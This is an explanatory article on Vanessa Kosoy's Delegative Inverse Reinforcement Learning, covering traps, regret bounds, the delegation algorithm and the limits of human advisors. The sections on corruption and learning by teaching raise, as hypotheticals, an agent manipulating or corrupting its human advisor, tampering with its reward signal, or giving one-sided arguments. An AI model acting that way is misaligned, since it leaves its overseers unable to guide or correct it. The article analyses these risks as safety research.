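# Vanessa Kosoy's Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning

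## Irreversible mistakes and unknown goals: the problem before 2017

Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning (DIRL) is a protocol that Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2017 for an agent that knows neither its environment nor its goal. On any round, the agent may let an advisor who knows both choose the action. In a post now on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, Kosoy proved that such an agent comes close to the best achievable value over long horizons if the advisor is rational enough. By 2019 she was a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. In *New paper* (2019), MIRI said her work on delegation aimed for a deep understanding of learning systems that have a human in the loop and come with formal guarantees, including of safety.

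The protocol addresses two problems that earlier work had mostly treated separately. The first is that an agent in an unfamiliar environment learns by trying things, and some mistakes are permanent. The second is that an agent meant to serve a person has to find out what that person wants.

### Regret and traps

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents acting in unknown environments. In each round, the agent picks an action from a finite set and then receives an observation. The environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation, given all past actions and observations and the latest action. The agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given all past actions and observations. A reward function scores each round with a number between 0 and 1. Kosoy calls an environment together with a reward function a universe.

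Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. Kosoy weights a reward n rounds ahead by e^(−n/t), where t is the time scale, and divides the total by the sum of the weights, so the value of a whole run lies between 0 and 1. At t = 100, the first hundred rounds carry about 63% of the weight and the first five hundred carry more than 99%. Many papers write the same discount as γ^n, where γ = e^(−1/t) and 1 − γ is roughly 1/t.

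Regret is the expected value of the best policy for the environment minus the expected value of the policy the agent follows. Suppose value is the sum of rewards over T rounds. If regret grows in proportion to T (linear regret), the agent keeps losing a fixed share of the reward it could have had. If regret grows more slowly than T (sublinear regret), the loss per round shrinks towards zero, and theorists take this as the formal meaning of "the agent learns the environment". The classic case is the multi-armed bandit, a row of K slot machines with unknown payouts. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues quote a worst-case regret of order √(KT) for this problem in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016). With ten machines, and ignoring constants, regret is about 100 after 1,000 rounds and 1,000 after 100,000 rounds, so the loss per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

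A bandit player can always go back and try another machine, but an agent that enters a trap cannot. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a two-state example. The agent starts in state s1, where action a keeps it in place and gives a reward of 1 each round. Action b moves it to state s2, where it stays and receives 0 forever, whatever it does. A second environment is identical except that the two actions are swapped. In either environment, the best policy achieves the maximum value of 1.

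An algorithm that does not know which of the two environments it is in has seen nothing to distinguish them before its first move, so it plays b first with the same probability p in both. That move ruins it with probability p in the first environment and 1 − p in the twin, and at least one of these probabilities is one half or more. The ruin is permanent, so the expected loss over T rounds in that environment is at least about T/2, which is linear in T. With discounting, the regret there stays at about one half or more however large t becomes.

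Kosoy's general definition of a trap is based on long-run value. In each state, actions are compared by the most value the agent can still obtain after taking them, in the limit as the time scale goes to infinity. The actions for which this limit is highest are safe, and every other action enters a trap. Since the comparison is with the other actions available, a decline that no policy could prevent is not a trap. At a finite time scale the distinction is less sharp, and a trap is an action that loses a substantial fraction of the value.

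### How standard theory set traps aside

Most regret bounds assume that the environment has no traps. Leike and colleagues call their version of this assumption recoverability. It compares an agent that follows the worst possible policy up to round n, and the optimal policy from then on, with an agent that is optimal from the start. Recoverability requires that the difference between the values the two agents can still obtain at round n go to 0 as n grows. The two-state example fails this test by the widest possible margin, because the first agent can obtain only 0 and the second can obtain 1. Under recoverability and some conditions on the discount, Leike and colleagues prove sublinear regret for Thompson sampling, an algorithm that repeatedly draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment for a while.

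The paper also proves, without assuming recoverability, that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal. This means that the value it can expect from its current position approaches the best value obtainable from that position. The paper acknowledges that this is close to worthless as a safety guarantee. Once an agent is in a trap, all its actions are equally bad, so they all count as optimal. Worse, an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because a trap might contain a large reward.

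Other regret bounds divide time into episodes. In some versions the environment returns to its starting state after each episode, so a mistake has no effect beyond its own episode. In others there is no reset, and the score for each episode compares the agent with a policy that is optimal for that episode only and starts from wherever the agent's earlier actions led. Kosoy points out that a fatal error then adds little to the agent's regret. Suppose an agent presses b in the first of 100,000 episodes of ten rounds each. It forgoes nearly a million units of reward, but its episodic regret is at most ten, because from the second episode on the agent and its comparison policy are both stuck in s2 earning nothing.

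Algorithms with such guarantees for broad classes of environments explore at random, so they end up in every trap they come across. An agent with one safe action and one fatal action that chooses between them by coin toss on 1% of rounds, and otherwise plays safe, has less than a 1% chance of surviving a thousand rounds. Random exploration does no harm in a video game that restarts. Kosoy gives an expensive spacecraft, surgery and rescue work as examples of where it is dangerous, in cases where no simulation captures enough of the physical world to train the system safely beforehand.

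### Bayesian paranoia

An agent can also fail by being too careful. A Bayes-optimal agent starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis about the universe, and chooses the policy with the highest expected value under that prior. Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 1/2 every round, while an untested one either gives 1 every round or leads to 0 forever. A patient agent that assigns the bad case a probability of 60% expects an average reward of 0.4 per round if it tries the new action and 0.5 if it doesn't. It therefore sticks with the familiar action, and since it learns nothing about the other one, it makes the same choice every round. If the untested action was in fact the good one, the agent loses half the achievable value, and a longer time scale does not help. Kosoy calls this "Bayesian paranoia".

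*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) had shown how far the effect can go for AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent whose prior covers every computable environment. For any computable policy, however foolish, and a threshold such as 0.01, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" under which AIXI follows that policy for as long as it expects the policy to yield more than 0.01. The prior puts about 99% of its weight on an environment that looks normal while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Following the policy produces the same observations whether or not deviation would be punished, so the agent never revises the 99%. Only the remaining 1% can contribute any expected reward after a deviation, and that is less than the agent expects from following the policy.

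The agent's caution is correct given its beliefs, so adding a little exploration doesn't solve the problem. In a world with real traps, the same exploration would eventually kill the agent.

### Learnability

In the 2017 post Kosoy set out which sets of universes an agent can hope to master. A metapolicy is a family of policies, one for each time scale t. It learns a set H of universes if, for every universe υ in H,

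best achievable value in υ at time scale t − value of the metapolicy in υ at time scale t → 0 as t → ∞.

The set H is learnable if some metapolicy learns it. The same metapolicy has to work for every member of H, so it cannot be designed around knowing which member is the true one.

This is close to sublinear regret as Leike and colleagues define it, except that their agent follows one fixed policy over ever longer runs, while Kosoy's may use a different policy for each t. The difference matters even when there is only one universe and the agent knows it completely. Suppose the agent has a button that works once. It receives nothing before pressing the button, and if it presses on round n, it receives 1 a round for the next n rounds and 0 after that. For a run of T rounds, the best plan is to press at T/2 and collect T/2. A fixed policy that presses at a definite time collects a fixed sum,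 which becomes negligible compared with T/2 as T grows, and one that never presses collects nothing, so regret is linear either way. A metapolicy can press later when t is larger. Any set containing only one universe is learnable, because the metapolicy can use the optimal policy for each t.

Dependence on t also changes what risks an agent can take. A fixed policy with probability p of entering a trap has regret at least of order pT. A metapolicy can reduce p as t grows, so the expected loss, as a share of the total, goes to zero.

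The pair of environments in the two-state example is still not learnable, even though each is learnable alone, because the agent must make a possibly fatal first move before it can tell which environment it is in. The set of all computable environments contains both, so it is not learnable either. The problem comes more from the agent's uncertainty about which environment it faces than from either environment itself. If a single environment instead flipped a fair coin to decide which action was fatal, even the best policy would survive only half the time, so an agent that guessed would have no regret.

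Two propositions make the definition useful. By Proposition 1, if a countable set of universes is learnable and a prior gives every universe in it positive probability, then the Bayes-optimal metapolicy for that prior learns the set. The proof starts with some metapolicy that learns the set. For any δ > 0, its regret averaged over the prior is below δ once t is large enough. The Bayes-optimal metapolicy does at least as well on average. Since regret is never negative, a universe with prior probability q contributes at most δ to that average, so the regret in that universe is at most δ/q. Because δ can be as small as one likes, the regret goes to zero as t grows.

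A designer therefore doesn't need to invent a special exploration rule. The designer only has to show that *some* metapolicy learns the set, because a Bayesian agent will then learn it too. Bayesian paranoia can't permanently stop the agent from doing well on a learnable set, although the division by q means that the agent may need a very long time scale before it does well in a universe to which its prior assigns a low probability.

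According to Proposition 2, a countable set of universes is learnable if every finite subset of it is. The proof puts the universes in order and uses, for each k, a metapolicy that learns the first k of them. The combined metapolicy follows the one for a short list at small t and moves to longer lists as t grows, switching only once the next metapolicy is nearly optimal on its own list. This works only because a metapolicy may change with t. The proposition allows Kosoy to prove her main theorem for finitely many hypotheses and then extend it to infinitely many, though it gives no rate of convergence for the infinite case.

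The remaining problem is how to make a set of environments with traps learnable. An agent cannot get the missing knowledge by trial and error. Kosoy observes that for any task people can already do, somebody has that knowledge, so the question is how to pass it on to the agent. Much of it is intuitive and therefore hard to write out as a formal specification, so she prefers a learning protocol that includes a person.

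### Learning from a person

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng helped to found around 2000, infers the reward function behind a person's behaviour. The standard form assumes that the person acts optimally. Even then, many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so algorithms pick one by a rule of thumb. A learner that has recovered a reward function this way still needs a method for exploring an unknown environment safely.

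*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the robot a partner in a game with the human rather than a passive observer. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning. The paper proves that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a single-agent planning problem with a partly hidden state. However, the game's definition includes the rules for how the world changes state, so the result does not cover a robot that must also discover which actions are fatal. The best pair also depends on the human and robot being able to coordinate perfectly in advance.

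The idea of asking for the next move goes back to Clouse's *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that Kosoy cites under the year 1997. In Clouse's "ask for help" setting, a reinforcement learner can ask a more competent agent for an action while it runs. Others studied how to use human help and prior knowledge to avoid disasters, but Kosoy found no proof of a regret bound for such a setting. Her 2017 protocol lets the learner ask for help, as Clouse's did, but hides the reward from it. This makes the protocol a special case of the cooperative game, but one in which the learner doesn't know the environment either.

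## The 2017 protocol: when the agent defers and what is proved

In each round of DIRL, the agent either picks an action itself or delegates the choice to the advisor, who can't hand it back. The environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. The agent sees the response and, if it delegated, the action the advisor picked. The reward, which the agent never sees, depends on the history of actions and responses but not on who chose the actions.

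The agent can still pursue the reward because each of its hypotheses includes a reward function. A hypothesis consists of an environment, a reward function and a model of the advisor, which gives the probability of each choice the advisor might make after any history. The agent can calculate how much reward a plan would yield under any one hypothesis, but it doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

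The agent updates its beliefs about the hypotheses by Bayes' rule. After each action, it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observed response. If it delegated, it also multiplies by the probability the hypothesis gave to the advisor's choice. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two hypotheses share the same environment and differ only in the goal, they give the same probability to every response, so only the advisor's choices can change the odds between them. For example, if the advisor would pick some action 60% of the time under one goal and 40% under the other, seeing that choice once moves the odds from 1:1 to 3:2.

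### How rational the advisor must be

The advisor's choices are useful evidence only if they depend on the goal. Kosoy's condition uses two quantities. V is the highest expected value obtainable from the current history onward, at time scale t and on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Q(a) is the highest value still obtainable if the next action is a:

Q(a) = (1 − e^(−1/t)) · r + e^(−1/t) · (expected V after a and the response to it).

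Here r is the reward attached to the current history, which the next action cannot change. V equals the largest Q, so V − Q(a) is the value that a loses even if every later choice is perfect. Definition 3 in Kosoy's post calls an advisor strictly β-rational if, after every history and for every action a,

α(a) ≤ exp[β(Q(a) − V)] · max α,

where α(a) is the probability that the advisor picks a and max α is the probability of the advisor's likeliest action. With β = 1,000, an action that loses 0.001 of the value can be at most 37% as likely as the favourite. An action that loses 0.01 can be at most 0.005% as likely.

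The advisor's most likely action must be optimal. If a is that action, α(a) equals max α, and the condition reduces to 1 ≤ exp[β(Q(a) − V)]. Since Q(a) never exceeds V and β is positive, this holds only if Q(a) = V. An advisor who picks the second-best action slightly more often than the best one therefore fails the condition for every β. Kosoy (2017) called the assumption rather strong for this reason in an October post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*.

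Whether a given β is large depends on the time scale t. Losing one round's reward lowers the normalised value by only about 1/t, so an advisor with a fixed β would become almost indifferent to such losses as t grew.

### The theorem

Kosoy proves that a countable list of universes, each with its own model of the advisor, is learnable if each advisor is β-rational in its universe and β(t)/t^(2/3) goes to infinity. Learnable means that a single metapolicy has regret that goes to 0 in every universe on the list. By Proposition 1, a Bayes-optimal agent whose prior gives every universe on the list a positive probability also learns the list.

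An environment may respond based on the entire history, need not have finitely many states, and may contain traps anywhere. However, the true universe and the true advisor must be on the list. The full theorem also allows some kinds of corruption, but the core of the proof concerns an advisor who always satisfies Definition 3.

### The algorithm in Lemma A

Kosoy first proves the result for a finite list of N universes by constructing an agent that learns it. Proposition 2 then extends the result to infinite lists. The agent in this proof, which Kosoy calls Lemma A, starts by giving all N hypotheses equal probability, and the construction requires t > N³. In each round the agent does the following:

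1. It updates its beliefs on what it has just observed.
2. It drops every hypothesis whose probability is t^(−1/3) or less, and rescales the rest.
3. For each action, it averages the loss V − Q(a) over the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities.
4. If the smallest of these expected losses is below ε = β^(−1) · t^(−1/3), it takes that action. Otherwise it delegates.

Every remaining hypothesis has a probability above t^(−1/3), so an action with an expected loss below ε loses less than 1/β under each of them. The agent therefore never takes an action on its own that would be a serious mistake under any hypothesis it still considers.

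Without step 2, this caution could make the agent delegate far too often. If some action is a trap under a hypothesis with a probability of one in 100,000, that could be enough to make the agent delegate, even though a single choice by the advisor would usually teach it very little about such an unlikely hypothesis. Step 2 avoids this by dropping such hypotheses, at the risk of dropping the true one.

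### Why the agent doesn't delegate often

The proof measures the agent's uncertainty by the entropy of its beliefs, the sum of −p ln p over the probabilities p of the hypotheses. The entropy is ln N when N hypotheses are equally likely, and it can't fall below zero. If each delegation reduces it by some minimum amount on average, the agent can't delegate very often.

Whenever the agent delegates, the advisor's choice is informative, because the remaining hypotheses give different probabilities for it. If they all gave the same probabilities, the advisor's most likely action would be the same under each of them. A β-rational advisor's most likely action is always optimal, so this action would have an expected loss of zero, and the agent would take it instead of delegating.

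To find out how informative, Kosoy divides the probability of each action by the probability of the favourite. Under a hypothesis where the action loses L, this ratio is at most e^(−βL). When the agent delegates, every action has an expected loss of at least ε, and every hypothesis has a probability of at least βε = t^(−1/3). It follows that the average ratio, for any action, is at most 1 − (1 − 1/e)βε. If the hypotheses all agreed about the advisor, the shared favourite would have an average ratio of exactly 1. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that relates differences between probability distributions to information, converts the gap into a minimum expected fall in entropy per delegation:

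(1 − 1/e)² / (8|A|²) · t^(−2/3),

where |A| is the number of actions. Dividing the initial entropy by this amount gives

expected number of delegations ≤ 8|A|² · ln N / (1 − 1/e)² · t^(2/3).

The bound covers the whole infinite run. Strictly, it applies to an imaginary agent that is given the true hypothesis if the probability of that hypothesis ever falls to the threshold. Kosoy uses this agent because dropping the true hypothesis would disrupt the entropy calculation. The real agent behaves identically unless the probability falls that low, and the chance that it ever does is at most (N − 1) · t^(−1/3), averaged over the N hypotheses.

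### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

The agent loses value both when it acts directly and when it delegates. Each direct action has an expected loss below ε, and about t rounds matter at time scale t, so direct actions lose at most about tε = t^(2/3)/β. When the agent delegates, a β-rational advisor loses at most |A|/(eβ) per choice on average, because x · e^(−βx) is never more than 1/(eβ). The agent delegates on the order of t^(2/3) times, so the total loss from delegation is also of order t^(2/3)/β.

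Kosoy chose the threshold to make the two match. Suppose ε were β^(−1) · t^(−s) for some other s, and the agent dropped hypotheses at t^(−s). The loss from direct actions would then be about t^(1−s)/β. Each delegation would yield information of order t^(−2s), so there would be up to order t^(2s) delegations, with a total loss of t^(2s)/β. Raising s makes the agent more cautious, which increases the loss from delegation but reduces the loss from its own mistakes. The larger of the two losses is smallest when 1 − s = 2s, which gives s = 1/3 and a loss of order t^(2/3)/β from each source. For this to vanish, β must grow faster than t^(2/3). This condition is sufficient for the proof, but Kosoy doesn't show that slower growth would make learning impossible.

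With the constants included, the regret averaged over the N hypotheses is at most

(1/t + 1 + 8|A|³ · ln N / (e(1 − 1/e)²)) · t^(2/3)/β(t) + (N − 1) · t^(−1/3).

The last term accounts for the regret that could result from dropping the true hypothesis. Since regret is never negative, the regret under any single hypothesis is at most N times the whole expression.

Kosoy later quoted the result as O(n^(2/3)) in the "traditional normalization", where regret is a sum of rewards over n rounds. Dividing the normalised regret by 1 − γ, which is about the same as multiplying it by t, converts it to this form. Kosoy makes the same conversion in a footnote to the 2019 paper. If β is of order t, both parts of the bound are of order t^(−1/3), and multiplying by t gives t^(2/3). The result is much weaker for an advisor who only just meets the theorem's condition. With β = t^0.7, total regret could grow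 like t^0.967, which is barely sublinear.

### An example with three actions

Kosoy illustrated the theorem with an environment that has three actions. Action 0 leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. Actions 1 and 2 do no lasting harm, and give rewards of 0 and 1 for the round, respectively. The agent's hypotheses are the six ways of assigning these roles to the three actions.

Kosoy describes the agent, for large t, as first delegating on the order of t^(2/3) times and then always taking the action the advisor picked most often. All the delegation happens at the start because there is only one state outside the trap. In an environment with more states, the agent might need to delegate again when it reached a new one. The agent does better than its advisor because it copies the advisor's most common choice without the errors.

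The figures in the table are calculated from the formulas above, not taken from Kosoy's post. They assume t = 10^6, an advisor who makes mistakes as often as Definition 3 permits, and an environment whose responses don't reveal which of the two harmless actions yields reward.

| At t = 10^6 | β = t^0.7 | β = t |
|---|---|---|
| Value of β | about 15,800 | 1,000,000 |
| Probability that the advisor picks action 2 | 50.4% | 73.1% |
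| Probability that the advisor picks the trap, at most | about e^(−15,800) | about e^(−1,000,000) |
| Threshold ε, as a share of one round's reward | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| Delegations by the agent in Lemma A | 1 | about 10 on average |
| Proved bound on expected delegations | 3.2 million | 3.2 million |
| Time scale at which the average-regret bound falls below 1 | above 10^76 | about 4.8 × 10^7 |

With β = t^0.7, the advisor practically never picks the trap but picks the other two actions with nearly equal probability. Action 1 loses only a millionth of the value, so its probability can be e^(−0.0158), or 98.4%, of action 2's.

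The proved bounds are very loose here. With three actions and six hypotheses, the limit on delegations is about 323 · t^(2/3). This is less than t only once t passes about 3.4 × 10^7, so at t = 10^6 it doesn't rule out delegating in every round that matters. The regret bound for β = t^0.7 is even looser, because it is above 1 and regret can never exceed 1.

The algorithm also performs badly at this time scale when β = t^0.7. After one delegation, the agent can be practically certain that the action it has just seen is not the trap. There is a 49.6% chance that the action gives no reward, so the expected loss from repeating it is 0.496 of one round's reward. That is below the threshold of 0.63, so the agent repeats the action forever, with barely more than a 50% chance that it is the right one. The threshold falls below one half only when t passes about a billion.

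This is a weakness of the agent in the lemma more than of the protocol. An agent that delegated until the odds between the two harmless actions reached 99 to 1 would need about 36,000 delegations on average and would lose less than 3% of the value. A Bayes-optimal agent with equal prior probabilities does at least as well on average.

The example also shows that the advisor may need to look only one round ahead. Kosoy considers an environment where the reward depends only on the last action and observation, and an advisor who applies softmax to the next reward, picking each action with probability proportional to e^(c × next reward) for some constant c. If the environment has no traps, a bad action loses only one round's reward, or about 1/t of the value. The advisor's β is therefore of order t, which is more than the theorem requires.

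The same advisor fails in the three-action example because actions 0 and 1 both give no immediate reward, so it is as likely to pick the trap as the harmless action. With c = 1, it enters the trap 21% of the time on the first delegation, and a longer time scale doesn't change this. The advisor has to weigh the long-run consequences of each action, not just the immediate reward.

### Why not always delegate, and why traps don't ruin the bound

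In the comments on the 2017 post, Tom Everitt, a research scientist at DeepMind, asked why the agent wouldn't let the advisor choose every time. Kosoy answered that this would lose a large fraction of the value. In the three-action example with β = t^0.7 and t = 10^6, an agent that always delegates gets about 50.4% of the achievable value. As t grows, that share falls toward one half, while the share for the agent in the theorem approaches 100%. Kosoy makes a similar point in the 2019 paper with a multi-armed bandit, where no action is dangerous, so even an advisor who chooses at random is safe. Always delegating to that advisor leaves a regret that doesn't shrink, unless all the arms have the same expected reward.

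Kosoy added that the theorem can include an explicit penalty for each delegation, for example to account for the advisor's time. If each penalty equals one round's reward, order t^(2/3) delegations reduce the normalised value by only order t^(−1/3), which still goes to zero.

Everitt also asked whether an agent that always saw some chance of an infinitely bad outcome would be better off asking every time. Kosoy replied that the framework has no infinite losses. Rewards are bounded and value lies between 0 and 1, so the agent can accept a small enough risk of a trap.

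That led to a more serious objection. The agent avoids traps mainly by delegating to an advisor who picks worse actions less often but may still pick any of them. Everitt argued that because the loss from a trap is finite, such an advisor enters one with positive probability, and so does the agent. A positive probability of permanent ruin should give linear regret, which would contradict the theorem.

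Kosoy answered that this reasoning applies only to a fixed policy. In DIRL, both the agent's policy and the advisor's depend on t, and the probability of entering a trap goes to 0 as t grows.

When the agent delegates, the advisor's chance of picking an action that loses a fixed share of the value shrinks exponentially as β grows. When the agent acts on its own and t is large enough, it can take such an action only if it has already dropped the true hypothesis. For the six hypotheses in the example, the average probability of dropping the true one is at most 5 · t^(−1/3), which is 5% at t = 10^6 and 0.5% at t = 10^9. Multiplying by t gives a contribution of at most 5 · t^(2/3) to total regret.

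## Can a human be the advisor? Corruption, ignorance and limited skill

The advisor in Lemma A satisfies Definition 3 after every possible history, which no person could do. People can be deceived, are unsure how the world works, and are bad at many of the things they want done. Kosoy addressed deception and ignorance in the 2017 post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and lack of skill in a 2018 research agenda.

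### Corruption

An advisor is corrupt once their choices no longer carry information about the true goal. This can happen if the agent manipulates the advisor or sabotages the channel that transmits the advisor's choices, or if someone else takes the advisor's place.

Definition 4 treats such an event as a set of histories. Once the event has occurred it can't be undone, so every continuation of a history in the set is also in the set. The event is avoidable if, for some metapolicy and some function D(t) that grows faster than t,

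- the metapolicy's regret goes to 0 as t grows, and
- the probability that the event occurs in the first D(t) rounds also goes to 0.

Rounds after D(t) have only e^(−D(t)/t) of the weight. If D(t) = t · ln t, for example, their share is 1/t, which is one millionth at t = 10^6. An agent can therefore delay an avoidable event until it hardly matters, with almost no loss.

Definition 5 lets the advisor do anything after the event. Before it, the advisor must be β-rational in a modified universe, where every round after the event yields the lowest expected average reward that any policy could get from that point on. (The formula in the post gives one minus this minimum, but Kosoy's explanation and proofs use the minimum.) In effect, the advisor acts as if corruption would put a reward-minimizing agent in control from then on.

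The agent in the proof learns these modified universes, so it treats corrupting the advisor like entering a trap. It also can't make its task easier by manipulating the advisor into endorsing a simpler goal, because each hypothesis has a fixed reward function that a corrupt advisor can't change.

This caution barely reduces the agent's value in the true universe. No policy does better in the modified universe than in the true one. The metapolicy in Definition 4 is nearly optimal in the true universe and almost never encounters the event in the rounds that matter, so it does nearly as well in the modified universe. The best achievable values in the two universes therefore converge, and an agent that approaches the best value in the modified universe also approaches the best value in the true one.

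A commenter on the post objected that Definition 4 is close to trivial for events that do no lasting harm. They took D(t) to be any function that grows more slowly than t, such as the constant 1. Then "getting hit in the face with a brick before round 3" would count as avoidable because of policies that dodge in round 1 and always get hit in round 2, as long as the brick does little harm. The current text excludes this example by requiring D(t) to grow faster than t, so the first D(t) rounds eventually include round 2, when those policies always get hit.

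The objection still partly holds, because Definition 4 requires only that some nearly optimal policy avoids the event, and the theorem limits how much value the agent loses, not how often it corrupts anyone. An agent that has already learned the goal could corrupt its advisor if the true reward function did not significantly penalize doing so.

Kosoy called her condition on the advisor "much too strong". By the time the advisor becomes corrupt, the agent may know enough to notice and continue without advice. Even an agent that relies only on its prior can usually do better than the worst possible policy.

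Suppose the best achievable value is 1, the worst is 0, and some action has a 1% chance of corrupting the advisor. Under this condition, the advisor must count that risk as a loss of about 0.01. At t = 10^6 and β = t^0.7, the advisor can then pick the action with at most about e^(−158) times the probability of its favourite action, and no human avoids corrupting influences that reliably.

On 30 November 2017 Kosoy published a replacement for Definition 5, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*. It assigns each action a loss L(a), which can be read off the advisor's behaviour:

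α(a) = exp[−β · L(a)] · max α.

L(a) is 0 for the advisor's favourite action and infinite for an action the advisor would never take. Definition 3 requires L(a) to be at least V − Q(a) on every round. The new definition only requires that, for any policy, the expected discounted sum of L over the whole run be at least the policy's regret, minus an amount that vanishes as t grows. The algorithm in Lemma A can then use L in place of V − Q. The theorem still requires β to grow faster than t^(2/3), and the regret bound gains only a term that goes to 0.

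Under the new definition, the advisor no longer has to imagine the worst possible future. In Kosoy's simple example, the advisor's behaviour in corrupt states can be arbitrary as long as reaching them requires an action the advisor would never take. The definition also covers partial corruption, where the advisor still responds to the goal but understates how much value actions lose. To compensate, the advisor must already have been more reluctant than necessary to take the actions that led to the corruption.

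The new definition is more general and elegant, but a human advisor is hardly more likely to satisfy it, because the required reluctance is still extreme. Suppose corruption can occur early in the run and makes the advisor understate every action's loss by up to one round's reward, or 1/t. Under Kosoy's sufficient condition, the advisor's earlier reluctance must then exceed the true losses by about 1, the entire value of the run. If the understatement is only a hundredth of one round's reward, the excess is about 0.01, which again means a factor of e^(−158) at t = 10^6 and β = t^0.7.

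### Ignorance

The theorem also assumes, in effect, that the advisor knows the true environment. Kosoy considered this unrealistic but saw no way for the agent to do without that knowledge, because no agent can learn environments like the two-state pair unaided. She therefore asked only that the agent do as well as anyone could with the advisor's knowledge.

In Corollary 1, the advisor has a goal and a probability distribution over environments, and is β-rational for the mixture of environments that this distribution describes. The agent knows neither the goal nor the distribution at the start, but under its prior every possible advisor is calibrated, so conditional on the advisor assigning an environment a probability of 30%, the agent does too. By the corollary, as t grows, a Bayes-optimal agent approaches the highest value that any policy could achieve on average over the advisor's beliefs.

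The proof treats the advisor's uncertainty as part of the world. A mixture of environments is itself an environment that picks one of them at random before the first round and never directly reveals which. The advisor knows this combined environment perfectly, so the main theorem applies to it.

In a 2018 comment on her agenda, Kosoy gave an example that shows how much depends on this step. There are two buttons, A and B. One sends you to Heaven and the other to Hell, you have no way to find out which is which, and if you press neither within a minute, you go to Hell. If "A is Heaven" and "B is Heaven" are separate environments, no agent can learn both. If there is instead a single environment in which a fair coin decides which button is Heaven, either button is optimal and, by definition, there is no trap.

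Kosoy concluded that whether something is a trap depends on which uncertainty one attributes to the agent and which to the world. Corollary 1 attributes all of the advisor's uncertainty to the world. Suppose one of two buttons, A and B, leads to Heaven and the other to Hell, and the advisor is 90% sure that A leads to Heaven. The agent presses A and achieves an expected value of 0.9, the best possible by the advisor's beliefs. If B was the button to Heaven, the agent goes to Hell and gets nothing, but the corollary still holds.

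Corollary 2 gives a stronger guarantee when the environments the advisor considers possible form a learnable set. The agent then approaches the best achievable value in whichever of them is true. Suppose an advisor is 60% sure that the left of two slot machines pays better, but the one on the right actually does. The agent can try both and correct the error while losing little reward. It can't do this with the buttons, because those two environments don't form a learnable set.

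Calibration is a strong assumption. If the designers have reason to think the advisor is overconfident and the agent's prior reflects this, the agent no longer meets the condition. The advisor must also update on evidence and plan ahead almost perfectly according to their own beliefs.

The commenter Kosoy was answering said that neither button environment should be ruled out, and preferred to give up on guarantees that hold in every environment and instead maximise expected value under a well-chosen prior. Kosoy thought a theory of intelligence should explain why intelligent agents do well in the actual world, not just on average over imagined ones. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she still listed traps among the unsolved problems and used almost the same pair of environments as an example.

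### Limited skill

An advisor who knows exactly what they want may lack the skill to get it. In the 2018 agenda, Kosoy imagines an offer to play chess against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, for a stake of $100. She would refuse because she would almost certainly lose. An AI watching her might be able to beat Kasparov, but it couldn't tell whether she refused because she was afraid of losing, didn't want more money, or thought there was something wrong with playing chess.

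The same wish for money leads to opposite choices at different levels of skill. A player with a 1% chance of winning expects to lose $98, while one with a 90% chance expects to gain $80. DIRL holds the advisor to the skilled player's standard if the agent's available actions include the moves of a winning game. V and Q assume perfect play from the next action on, which makes accepting the bet optimal. Definition 3 then requires the advisor to be more likely to accept than refuse. Kosoy therefore thought it would be hard to prove that an AI could learn a person's preferences from demonstrations and then satisfy them much better than the person can.

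She compared the difficulty to the difference between solving a problem and checking a solution, which is the subject of the P versus NP question in complexity theory. A person may recognise a good result without being able to produce one, so a reward signal from the person can convey more than a demonstration. But people also find it hard to produce a reward signal that reflects everything they value. An agent that can interfere with the signal has an incentive to do so. If the goal is distant, the signal may also provide little information until the agent reaches it.

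Kosoy proposed to remedy this by letting the human learn from the AI. Suppose the task is to match the points of two networks so that their connections coincide. If the human often can't find the match, the human's demonstrations may not reveal what the task is. The AI can instead make several guesses about the task, offer the human an answer that fits each, and see which answer the human accepts.

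Her protocol for this, Learning By Teaching, has two human roles: an advisor, who gives advice, and an operator, who acts on it. At any moment, the AI chooses one of three modes:

- In mode I, the advisor and the operator carry on without the AI.
- In mode II, the AI gives the advice and the operator acts.
- In mode III, the AI replaces the operator and acts directly.

Everyone sees what happens in the environment. The advisor's messages would probably be in ordinary language, and the AI also has to learn what they mean. Bad advice in mode II could corrupt the operator, and a bad action in mode III could do irreversible damage. The AI would reduce both risks by learning from the two humans which advice and actions are safe.

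The 2018 agenda contains no regret bound for this protocol. To be useful, the AI has to give advice that the human advisor would be unlikely to think of, but to be safe, it has to stay within the range of advice that a human could give. In 2019 Kosoy wrote that this limit did not protect well enough against manipulation, because the AI could present every argument a human might make for a position and none against it. She proposed strengthening the protocol by assuming that people judge well when they hear a debate in which at least one side gives optimal advice.

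### Plans the advisor doesn't understand

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, questioned in 2018 whether an advisor could reliably avoid even catastrophic actions. To judge the next step, the advisor would have to understand much of the AI's reasoning, including its model of the world.

Kosoy agreed that taking over from an AI is different from acting alone. The advisor can see what the AI has done but not why, even if the AI has behaved exactly as the advisor would have. In principle, one could infer the likely reasons from the history of actions and observations, but the computation would be intractable.

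Taylor replied that this was only part of the problem, because the AI also changes the world the advisor has to act in. If the AI is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and the advisor doesn't know how reactors work, the advisor's next choice may be dangerous even if they normally choose sensibly.

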